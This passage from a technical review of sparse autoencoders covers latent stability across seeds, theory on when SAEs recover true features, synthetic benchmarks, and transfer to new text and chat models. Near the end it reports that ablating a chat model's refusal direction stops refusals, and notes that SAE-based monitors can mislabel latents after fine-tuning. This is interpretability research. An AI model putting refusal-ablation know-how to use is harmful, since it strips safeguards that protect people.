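Some independent evidence also suggests that unstable latents relate to something real. Many of them concern spelling, and Chanin and colleagues found in the first-letter experiments that Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words and uses them. If GPT-2 does the same, its unstable latents may reflect real spelling information but be poor units for describing it.

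So instability is weak evidence against any particular latent, but much stronger evidence against treating one dictionary as an inventory of the model's features. Each orphan, a latent with no match in the other run, either corresponds to a feature that the other run missed or corresponds to nothing in the model. Unless the matching rule is at fault, at least one of the two dictionaries is therefore wrong as a list of features. Paulo and Belrose similarly conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

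When two training runs find the same subspace but different latents within it, claims about the subspace hold across runs, but claims about individual latents don't. A researcher could say that the subspace carries information about spelling, delete it, or train a probe on it, and expect similar results from another seed. The researcher couldn't expect another seed to reproduce the number of features there, the name given to a particular direction, or a circuit diagram with that direction as a node. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a case of this kind in networks trained to solve physics equations. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a summary measure of where causal effects were concentrated stayed stable across separately trained networks.

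### Training for agreement

Some researchers want to make agreement between runs a goal in itself. According to Suvorikova and colleagues, a 2025 position paper by Song and colleagues argued that consistency should be one of the main standards for judging SAEs. C2R, a method Jin and colleagues proposed in 2026, explicitly trains for it. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues (2025) developed for vision models, tie each decoder direction to representative points in the training data to stop it from varying freely with the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on GPT-2 but couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

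Changing the training loss caused a similar problem. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which activations vary little. A loss that gives those directions more weight made the SAEs more stable but substantially worse at reconstruction.

Pooling worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting SAE briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Its scores on *SAEBench* were mixed but close:

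| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one class without the others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

An SAE built from the latents least likely to reappear did worse than one trained equally briefly from random weights. However, the brief training also made some of the pooled latents less likely to reappear, which suggests that less stable directions do help with reconstruction. A drawback of pooling is that it requires training several SAEs to get one.

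Agreement between runs is not evidence about the model if the training setup causes it. For example, two runs that used the same frozen decoder directions would agree perfectly, whatever the model had learned. Li's control SAEs with frozen random directions still explained 81.5% of the variance at one layer of DINOv2, compared with 89.5% for ordinary SAEs, although they used about twice as many active latents. A milder version of this problem may affect archetypal SAEs. Li cites work by Brzozowski and Chung that traced the stability of these SAEs to how they start training and to the metric used to score it.

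SAEs can also agree because they started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope did. They suspect this is why earlier researchers could match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 so well. Both they and Gerasimov and colleagues varied the seed in their own experiments but kept the order of the training data fixed, so fully independent runs might agree less than these studies suggest.

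Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights to check whether SAE training produces stable latents from any activations. The share of stable latents collapsed, but automatic explanations could still score highly. Stability therefore depends on something the model has learned, which makes it a useful check on interpretability scores. But a stable latent isn't necessarily a single feature of the model. Every run has the same pressure for sparsity, so if folding "starts with S" into the latent for "short" lowers one SAE's training loss, it will probably lower the others' too.

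## When training can recover true features

Comparing training runs can't settle whether SAEs find the model's features. Another approach is to work out which conditions on the model, the data and the training would guarantee that an SAE finds them. Peng and colleagues state precise conditions under which an SAE learns the most common atomic features first and adds rarer ones as it gets wider.

### Four premises

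Their argument assumes the following:

1. Every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of the model's $M$ features, with no negative strengths and nothing left over. No combination of up to $2K$ features comes close to cancelling out.
2. The features occur in rich combinations. Each one sometimes occurs without any other given feature, and strengths vary continuously.
3. The SAE has the right number of active latents, $K$.
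4. Training gets near the optimum, so the SAE's loss is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest loss possible at its width.

The rule against cancelling ensures that an activation determines its features. If $A$ is the matrix of feature directions, the rule requires $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. Suppose two different lists of feature strengths, each with at most $K$ non-zero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries, and $A$ would map it to zero, contradicting the inequality.

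The uniqueness result from the "sidewalktree" example also applies to smaller dictionaries, provided that feature strengths vary enough. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions can describe every activation exactly only if it sometimes uses at least $2K$ of them at once. For example, if the model has a million features and $K$ is 32, a dictionary with just one direction fewer than a million needs at least 64 active latents for some input, instead of 32.

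Each premise is open to doubt. The dense signals that Sun and colleagues found don't fit an exact sparse code, and nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. The premise about training requires the lowest loss that any method of choosing the active latents could reach. An SAE has to choose them using one dot product per latent, so its loss might stay well above that minimum even after perfect training.

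### What the guarantee covers

Trained SAEs have far fewer latents than the model presumably has features, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The main theorem covers this case. Number the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

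$T(m)$ is the total frequency of all features beyond the $m$-th, and the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. "Recovers" means that one decoder direction is nearly parallel to the feature's direction and its latent is active on nearly the same inputs as the feature.

The proof compares two losses. A dictionary made of the $m$ most common features has an error only when a rarer feature occurs, so its loss is at most $K\,T(m)$. A well-trained SAE's loss can't be much higher. If the SAE represented feature $i$ badly, it would have an error on a good share of the inputs where feature $i$ occurs, which would add roughly $p_i$ times a constant to its loss. When $p_i$ is large enough compared with $T(m)$, that addition would exceed the SAE's total loss, so the SAE must represent feature $i$ well.

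The number of features this covers depends on how fast their frequencies fall. If they fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, Peng and colleagues show that the guaranteed number grows at least as fast as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. The following figures are calculated from their theorem and don't appear in the paper. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is about $1/m$ in the same units, and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Making the SAE eight times wider then guarantees only 2.8 times as many features. Even if $C$ were 1, the guarantee would cover only 362 features for an SAE with 131,072 latents.

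If frequencies fall as $1/i$, the tail may be too heavy for any guarantee. $T(m)$ is then about $\ln(M/m)$, which is 6.9 for a model with a thousand times as many features as the SAE has latents. The most common feature has a frequency of 1 in these units, so even that feature fails the condition unless $C$ is below 0.15. Michaud and colleagues measured slopes shallower than $1/i$ for latents in Gemma Scope. If the model's features follow the same pattern, the theorem may guarantee nothing about them.

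The constant is a bigger problem. It depends on $K$, and even with the most favourable values for everything else, the proof gives a constant above $10^{19}$ when two features are active at a time and one with more than 3,000 digits when 32 are active. The theorem therefore describes what happens as the tail shrinks to almost nothing. It can't predict how many features any SAE of practical size will find, so the case for the theory has to rest on experiments. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, and in their simulations SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than it guarantees.

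### Do latents persist as the dictionary grows?

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, and raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the SAEs got wider.

If SAEs learn common features first, a narrow SAE's latents should mostly reappear in every wider one. In the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 at all five larger widths. For Nemotron the figure was 69%. When the researchers compared latents by the texts that activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

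They also trained second copies of three Gemini SAEs with different seeds, which helps to interpret these numbers:

| Width | Directions matched at every larger width | Share | Directions shared with another seed at the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 | 59% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 2,974 | 73% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 15,881 | 48% | 54% |

The number of persistent latents grows steadily with width, as the theory predicts, though the rows aren't strictly comparable: latents in the narrowest SAE need matches in eight wider SAEs, while those in the widest SAE in the table need matches in only two. At 32,768 latents, more than half of the directions don't persist, but nearly as many change when only the seed changes. The seed therefore probably accounts for most of that loss, rather than latents splitting as the dictionary grows.

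Persistent latents also tend to be the common ones. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a latent's frequency predicted whether it would persist with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

A simpler process might produce the same pattern. For example, if the vectors just fell into clusters by topic, every SAE might find the largest clusters. The researchers checked this with k-means, which assigns each text to its nearest cluster centre. As they increased the number of clusters, all the clusters got smaller. Wider SAEs instead kept about as many common latents as narrow ones and added a long tail of rare ones.

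### Training on different text

The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different text will share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of mixtures. The match rate for principal components, which also depend on the training text, was mostly near zero and never above 15%.

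Only two of the ten pairs of mixtures share no datasets, so shared text may explain some of the higher figures. One of those two pairs has the datasets built from Wikipedia in one mixture and the rest in the other. This is a fairly demanding split, although both mixtures consist largely of questions and answers. Latents that were common in both mixtures were much more likely to match, which fits the theory well, but 41% to 74% of directions still had no match.

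### Do general features come back?

Peng and colleagues consider hierarchical families made of a parent feature and two children, where the parent is active whenever either child is. They prove that a wide enough SAE has a latent for the parent and one for each child, at least for common families. This result is surprising because narrower latents often replace general ones as SAEs get wider.

If "pet" is a parent feature with "dog" and "cat" as its children, an SAE with only one latent for the family learns a blend that is active for every pet. With two latents, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent covers all pets. With three, it can represent each feature with its own latent, so one latent again covers all pets.

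This seems to contradict the earlier result that sparsity rewards absorption. The two differ in what they assume about strengths. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the strengths of the parent and child, and $a_p$ and $a_c$ their directions. For any $\lambda$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

Absorption uses a negative $\lambda$. When both strengths are 1, $\lambda = -1$ turns the parent's latent off whenever the child is present, as with "starts with S" and "short". But if the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, the parent's latent would need a negative activation, which an SAE can't produce. Peng and colleagues assume the child is sometimes stronger, which leaves only a positive $\lambda$. The directions can still vary, but each latent is active on exactly the right inputs. Whether general latents survive in a real model may therefore depend on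 how its features vary in strength, which nobody has measured well.

To test the prediction, the researchers looked for latents that detect known categories: the first one or two letters of a word, a city's country and continent, and a species' biological groups. For each category, they chose the best single latent and threshold on half of the data and scored the pair on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest in one of the two widest SAEs.

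In some cases, a general latent disappeared and came back. The table lists how many words with each two-letter beginning activated the Gemini SAE's best latent for "starts with a":

| Width | Active latents | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The widest SAE also uses 128 active latents, four times as many as the narrower ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. So the return of "starts with a" is poor evidence that width restores general features, and better evidence that too low an L0 suppresses them, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes a suitable L0, but the theory's most striking prediction loses much of its support.

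### How much the embedding tests show

The experiments used embedding models, whose embeddings are their final output, whereas the later layers of a language model compute with the activations. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model computes with the persistent latents. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. The results might well be weaker for language models, since autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from two different seeds shared so few latents.

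A threshold of 0.7 also can't distinguish an atomic feature from an equal mixture of two, as in the stitching experiments, so some of the 73% may be mixtures that wider SAEs separate. The theory predicts such mixtures, but finding one doesn't mean the narrow SAE has recovered an atomic feature.

The strongest reason to take the theory seriously is that it explains why some studies report stability and others report instability. If SAEs find common features reliably and rare ones haphazardly, latents will look stable when a study weights them by frequency and unstable when it counts them equally. However, the share of unmatched latents is large enough that other explanations remain open. These latents might be rare atomic features, but they might also be blends or pieces of a signal that has no atomic features.

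### Narrower conditions for recovery

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion for SAEs that use the same weights for the encoder and decoder and have no biases. It proves full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. Typical SAEs have dozens of active latents per input. If that even roughly reflects how many of the model's features are active, real activations are far from this limit.

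The disagreement with Peng and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because "recovery" means different things. In *On the Limits*, the best decoder directions are exactly the true feature directions even in the cases that count as failures, and only the latent activations are wrong. By this report's definitions, such a dictionary is complete, and the error is in the encoder.

Some of the failures also come from activations that no method could decode. In one example, three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so they add to zero. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 then give the same activation as strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The SAE wrongly returns 0.3, 0 and 0, but no decoder could determine from the activation which of the first two lists was the true one. The rule against cancelling excludes cases like this, so both results can be correct. Neither result shows how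 often features in a real model come close to cancelling.

### Stuck in training

Training may not reach the best dictionary, even if that dictionary matches the features. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses the loss of SAEs, transcoders and related methods when features are so sparse that they mostly occur alone. It finds two separate problems.

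A loss of zero doesn't imply recovery when there are more latents than features. For example, suppose the true features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the SAE's three latents point along $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, scaled to length 1. With a ReLU and matching encoder weights, two latents with activations of 0.71 reconstruct either feature perfectly, yet no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature. Like the rotated axes in the comparison of seeds, this solution needs more active latents than the true dictionary, so a limit of one active latent would rule it out.

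The other problem is what Tang and colleagues call a spurious partial minimum, where the loss is higher than necessary but can't be lowered by changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone. In their example, an SAE has to represent the same two features with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. One latent is active for both features and reconstructs each as $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$, while the other is dead. The total squared error is 1, although 0 is possible.

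Turning the working latent towards either feature doesn't reduce the total error, because the error on one feature falls by exactly as much as the error on the other rises. The dead latent could remove the error, but it gets no training signal because it is never active. Tang and colleagues prove that such points are common. One exists for every way an encoder could divide the features among the latents so that at least one latent responds to several features.

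These traps are a reason to restart dead latents during training. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, its final loss was lower than without restarts. They also describe absorption as a pattern that occurs in these traps, which better training could avoid. But Chanin and colleagues showed that absorption can also lower the loss that training minimizes, in which case better training would make absorption more likely.

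The theorem from Peng and colleagues assumes that the latents are sparse enough and the loss is nearly optimal. The two problems don't contradict the theorem, but they show that its assumptions can fail in very simple cases.

### Tests with known features

Researchers can check recovery directly on artificial activations, because they choose the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. In one version all features were equally common, and in the other their frequencies varied by a factor of about 20,000.

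Tang and colleagues ran an easier test, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 latents. The share of features recovered differed greatly between the tests and the types of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | Korznikov and colleagues, varied frequencies | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 84.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 84.8% |
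| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 83.7% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0% |

The autoencoder types that failed when features had equal frequencies still explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. Tang and colleagues used a stricter cutoff of 0.95, but that doesn't explain why JumpReLU recovered no features, since its best matches had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with about 0.15 for random directions.

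The test from Korznikov and colleagues is very hard. Formulas from Garg and colleagues imply that recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes roughly 100 dimensions with the best possible decoder and over 3,000 with a linear one, ignoring constants. Interference would make dozens of absent features look as strong as a present one. TopK's near-perfect result is surprising given this difficulty, and it shows that the other types of autoencoder missed features that could be found. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on the number of active features per input leaves training less room to find alternatives.

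When features varied in frequency, almost all the ones the SAEs recovered were among the most common, which supports the order of recovery that Peng and colleagues predict. However, these SAEs had as many latents as there were features, so $T(m)$ was zero, and the theorem would guarantee that they recover every feature if its premises held. The premise that training is near-optimal fails here. The true dictionary could reconstruct everything, so the lowest possible loss is zero, and so is any fixed multiple of it, but an SAE that explains 71% of the variance has a loss above zero.

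Features with realistic relationships may be even harder to recover. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a synthetic test related to feature hierarchies in which at most 3.6% of the true features in any run had their own latent with a similarity above 0.95. The paper presents this as a gap between what training finds and what is recoverable in principle.

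*SynthSAEBench* includes correlated features, hierarchies and superposition at a larger scale, and it reproduces several problems of SAEs on language models, such as latents performing poorly as classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses it to test SAE benchmarks. The test set includes SAEs with scrambled or random weights and an "oracle" that has the true feature directions and strengths. A reliable benchmark should rank the oracle highest and the damaged SAEs lowest. The oracle covers only the first 4,096 of 16,384 features, because the paper assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly those. This design can't test the recovery principle because it assumes the principle is true.

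Counting close matches in direction may also overstate recovery. Many tests ignore the sign of the cosine similarity, so they can match one latent to two opposite features even though it can be active for only one of them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes latents that match a true direction but have no causal effect, and traces some of them to such opposite pairs. It argues for testing each supposedly recovered feature by intervening on it.

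Models trained on board games are a compromise between artificial vectors and ordinary language models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues proposed using them to measure progress in dictionary learning. The activations come from a real network, and researchers can use the rules of the game to list properties to look for, such as which piece stands on which square. The list is only a guide, however, because the network may represent the board in some other way.

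### Comparing SAEs with random ones

For ordinary language models, researchers have to rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether those scores would be worse for SAEs that had learned very little. They trained three versions of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, each restricting what training could change. In the first, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the second, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

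| Score | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small enough that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. This undermines a common argument for SAEs, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn which texts should activate each latent, and that may be enough for a clear explanation. The 0.8 limit is also fairly loose, because a direction at that limit can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, and so can carry substantial learned information.

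Korznikov and colleagues chose that limit because they had noticed that the loss levels off early in training, while decoder directions are still close to where they started. If SAEs can reach a low loss by slightly adjusting random directions, many final directions will depend on the random seed, which would help explain why so many latents differ between runs.

A different control keeps the SAE intact and randomizes the language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* indicates that explanation scores don't reliably pass this test either. Stability does better, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights. The same control would make the tests from Peng and colleagues more convincing. If SAEs on an untrained embedding model also kept most of their latents as they grew, persistence would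 be weak evidence of learned features. If they kept few, the persistence in the trained model would be much harder to attribute to the way SAEs train.

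## How a dictionary holds up on inputs unlike its training data

An SAE that has recovered the model's own features should work on any text the model can process, because those features don't depend on the SAE's training data. If it has instead learned combinations of features that were common in that data, it may fail on text with other combinations. Testing an SAE on unfamiliar text is another way to find out which it learned. Such tests also matter in practice because many people use SAEs that someone else trained on general web text.

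Inputs are out of distribution for an SAE if they come from a different source than its training data. They may still resemble the language model's training data, which usually includes far more text than the SAE's.

### Three ways to fail

An SAE can fail on new inputs in three ways:

- Its reconstruction gets worse, so the FVU is higher than on the training data.
- A latent changes its role, meaning that it is active on something other than what its label describes.
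- A latent is missing, because the new inputs contain a feature that was too rare in training to get one.

Each of these problems can happen without the others. If an SAE lacks a latent for a rare feature, the FVU barely changes. An SAE could also reconstruct activations on new text accurately even though some of its latents' labels no longer fit. Reconstruction could get worse while every label stays correct, for example if familiar features are weaker than in training and fall below their latents' thresholds.

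A latent's role can change on new text even though the SAE's weights are fixed after training and a given activation vector always activates the same latents. This is because new text produces different activations, or the same ones in different proportions. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of tokens about chemistry and 0.1% of all other tokens. If 1% of the text is about chemistry, about 90% of the tokens that activate the latent are about chemistry. If only one token in 10,000 is about chemistry, that share drops to 8%, and the label "chemistry" is wrong for most of the tokens that activate the latent.

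### A blue square the SAE has never seen

The coloured shapes from earlier show all three failures at once. Suppose the training data has every combination of three colours and three shapes except blue squares. The SAE that learns combinations now has eight latents, each with a direction such as $(c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{circle}})/\sqrt{2}$. A new input, a blue square, has the activation $x = c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$, whose squared length is 2.

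Only four of the eight latents overlap with $x$: blue circle, blue triangle, red square and green square. By symmetry, the best reconstruction uses them equally. If each has an activation of $\sqrt{2}\,u$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = u\,(2c_{\text{blue}} + 2s_{\text{square}} + c_{\text{red}} + c_{\text{green}} + s_{\text{circle}} + s_{\text{triangle}})$$

and the squared error is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = 2(1 - 2u)^2 + 4u^2$$

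This is smallest at $u = \tfrac{1}{3}$, where it equals $\tfrac{2}{3}$, or one third of the squared length of $x$. The other four latents can't help, because they would add more of the red, green, circle and triangle directions, and the reconstruction already has too much of those. With fewer active latents the error is larger:

| Active latents allowed | Share of squared length left over |
|---|---|
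| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 or more | 33% |

These figures assume ideal activations, and a real encoder would do worse. The dot product of $x$ with each of the four directions is 0.71, so with the earlier JumpReLU threshold of 1, no latent is active and the SAE reconstructs none of the input. If the threshold is 0.5 and the activations equal the dot products, all four latents are active but too strongly, and the squared reconstruction error is half of the squared length of $x$. Anyone reading the latents would then conclude that the input contains a blue circle, a blue triangle, a red square and a green square.

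The dictionary of six separate colours and shapes reconstructs $x$ exactly by combining "blue" and "square", which each have a dot product of 1 with $x$. It does so even though the two never appeared together in the SAE's training data.

The eight directions can be combined to represent a blue square, since blue circle plus red square minus red circle equals $c_{\text{blue}} + s_{\text{square}}$. An SAE can't use this combination because its latent activations can't be negative.

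The dictionary that fails on blue squares gets better training scores, so the problem would not show up in them. A real SAE probably has some general latents and some that stand for combinations, so its failures should be milder than this.

### A GPT-2 SAE on French, German and code

By Dorrell's condition, no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another latent is. Dorrell also checked the condition on text that the SAE wasn't trained on. The SAE had 24,576 latents at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. Each test used about 65,000 tokens. No pair of latents violated the condition on the training text or English Wikipedia, but some pairs did on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and code.

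In the French and German cases, one latent of each pair responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", and the other is a general grammar latent, for example for "as" and "like". On OpenWebText the two are almost never active together. One of the grammar latents was active 2,129 times, and the foreign-word latent was off for 2,115 of those. In French text, the foreign-word latent is active so widely that it is on whenever the grammar latent is. The label "foreign word" is arguably still correct there, but it is no longer very informative.

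The change is greater in code. A latent that responds to stray spaces in prose is active on indentation. A latent for islands and beaches ("Sapelo Island") is active on some of the more deeply nested indentation, so its label would be misleading in a Python file.

Dorrell suggests using the condition as a cheap check of whether a dictionary still fits the data. A violation does show that the dictionary isn't optimal for the new text. Passing the check means much less, as another of Dorrell's experiments makes clear. It applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers of GPT-2, on the same English text:

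| Layer | FVU | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

At layer 7, the error is twice as large as at layer 8, and there are no violations. At layer 10, the SAE does worse than guessing the average activation, and only three pairs out of millions fail.

Dorrell's second condition, on features left in the reconstruction error, gives some evidence of missing latents. On French and German, the largest directions in the error varied more than on OpenWebText (standard deviations of 4 to 9, compared with about 3), but no latent violated the condition. On code, four latents in the main SAE violated it by 1% to 5%. In a much smaller SAE, 18 of the 768 latents violated it, some by nearly a factor of two. All of them overlapped with one direction in the error that runs from indentation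 to fragments of variable names. The SAE therefore seems to lack latents for some of the structure of code, which existing latents partly represent instead.

GPT-2 itself was trained mostly on English, so its activations may be less orderly on French than on English. The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the SAE and how much from GPT-2.

### From base models to chat models

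Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations and human feedback. When researchers apply an SAE trained on the base model to the chat model, both the model's weights and the format of the text differ from those the SAE was trained on.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used the same web text for the base and chat models, so that only the weights differed. When they inserted an SAE trained on base Mistral-7B into the chat version, the loss was nearly the same as with an SAE trained on the chat version, though the base SAE used more active latents. Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

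There were two exceptions. SAEs didn't transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ more than usual. In every model, SAEs also failed on the few activations that are far longer than the rest, mostly at the start-of-text marker and some line breaks. These made up less than 1% of activations, but the errors spread to later tokens, so most tests excluded them. Further training on the chat model fixed the problem for Mistral. After 5 million tokens, the base SAE was about as good as one trained from scratch on 800 million.

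In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new text from that of new weights in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models with general text, then measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Moving the base models from general text to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and switching to the chat models on the same conversations added another 2–3%. It isn't clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The new text therefore had about twice the effect of the new weights. FVU hardly rose for the Qwen 2.5 SAEs, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations.

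So reconstruction survives fairly well, but do the latents keep their roles? Galichin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones, which they call feature drift. To test this, they fed identical text to both models and kept the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about one token in seven. They then computed two ratios:

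$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{\text{latents active in both}}{\text{latents active in either}}$$

ER was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction of the chat activation was closer to that activation than the base model's own activation was. An ER below 1 is easy to achieve. If the two models' activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, so any SAE with a smaller squared error than that would score below 1.

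IR was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means that with 100 active latents per token, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. That is a large difference, but two equally dissimilar activations from a single model would probably activate different latents too. The ratios are consistent with drift, but they don't rule out that fine-tuning also adds features that the base SAE approximates with several latents, much as the eight combinations approximate a blue square.

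### The refusal direction and the choice of training data

Refusal is a useful test of what an SAE misses, because researchers already know a direction to look for. In chat models, the refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing this direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

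Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens each. One learned from general text (the Pile) and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text:

| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
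|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Conversations | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| General text | Conversations | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| General text | General text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| Conversations | General text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

Each SAE explained about 6 points less variance on the other's training text than the SAE trained on that text. Each also used 12 to 14 more latents per token there than on its own training text, as one would expect if it were reconstructing unfamiliar activations from latents that represent something else.

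The two SAEs differed much more on refusal than the six-point gap suggests. It took more than 32 latents from the general SAE to describe the refusal direction as well as a single latent from the conversation SAE. The conversation SAE's most important latents for refusal were active at the end of harmful requests, while one of the general SAE's three most important was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The general SAE's closest match to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words like "bomb", rather than specifically to requests the model would refuse.

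This seems to happen because the SAE has no latent for harmful instructions. They are rare in general text, so a latent for them would do little to reduce the training loss, while mentions of harm are common enough for the SAE to learn one.

Kissane and colleagues also trained two SAEs on the base model. The one trained with conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with general text, so the training text mattered more than the model version. Galichin and colleagues got consistent results on much larger models. The refusal study used one small model and one SAE per condition, and many latents change with the random seed, so the 32-to-1 ratio may not be typical.

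A base SAE trained on general text can still capture part of refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 latents from such an SAE that were most selective for harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true direction, so it captured about 26% of that direction's squared length, compared with about 3% expected from 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Removing the approximation from the chat model's activations reduced refusals about as much as removing the true direction. When they picked the 64 latents by their activity in the base model instead, the effect was much weaker, and only five latents were in both sets.

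This is good evidence that the chat model uses some directions that already had latents in the base SAE in new situations. But 74% of the refusal direction remains unexplained, and it could include features that the base model lacks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that earlier work with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for both models, had found concepts with no direction in the base model. As the title suggests, though, the sparsity penalty in crosscoders can produce artefacts, so those findings are not straightforward evidence of new features.

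For anyone using an SAE as a monitor, the distinction between a drifted latent and a new feature may matter less than it seems. If fine-tuning makes an old latent active on harmful requests, its label, written from the base model's text, is out of date even though the SAE reconstructs the activations well.

### Retraining or adding latents

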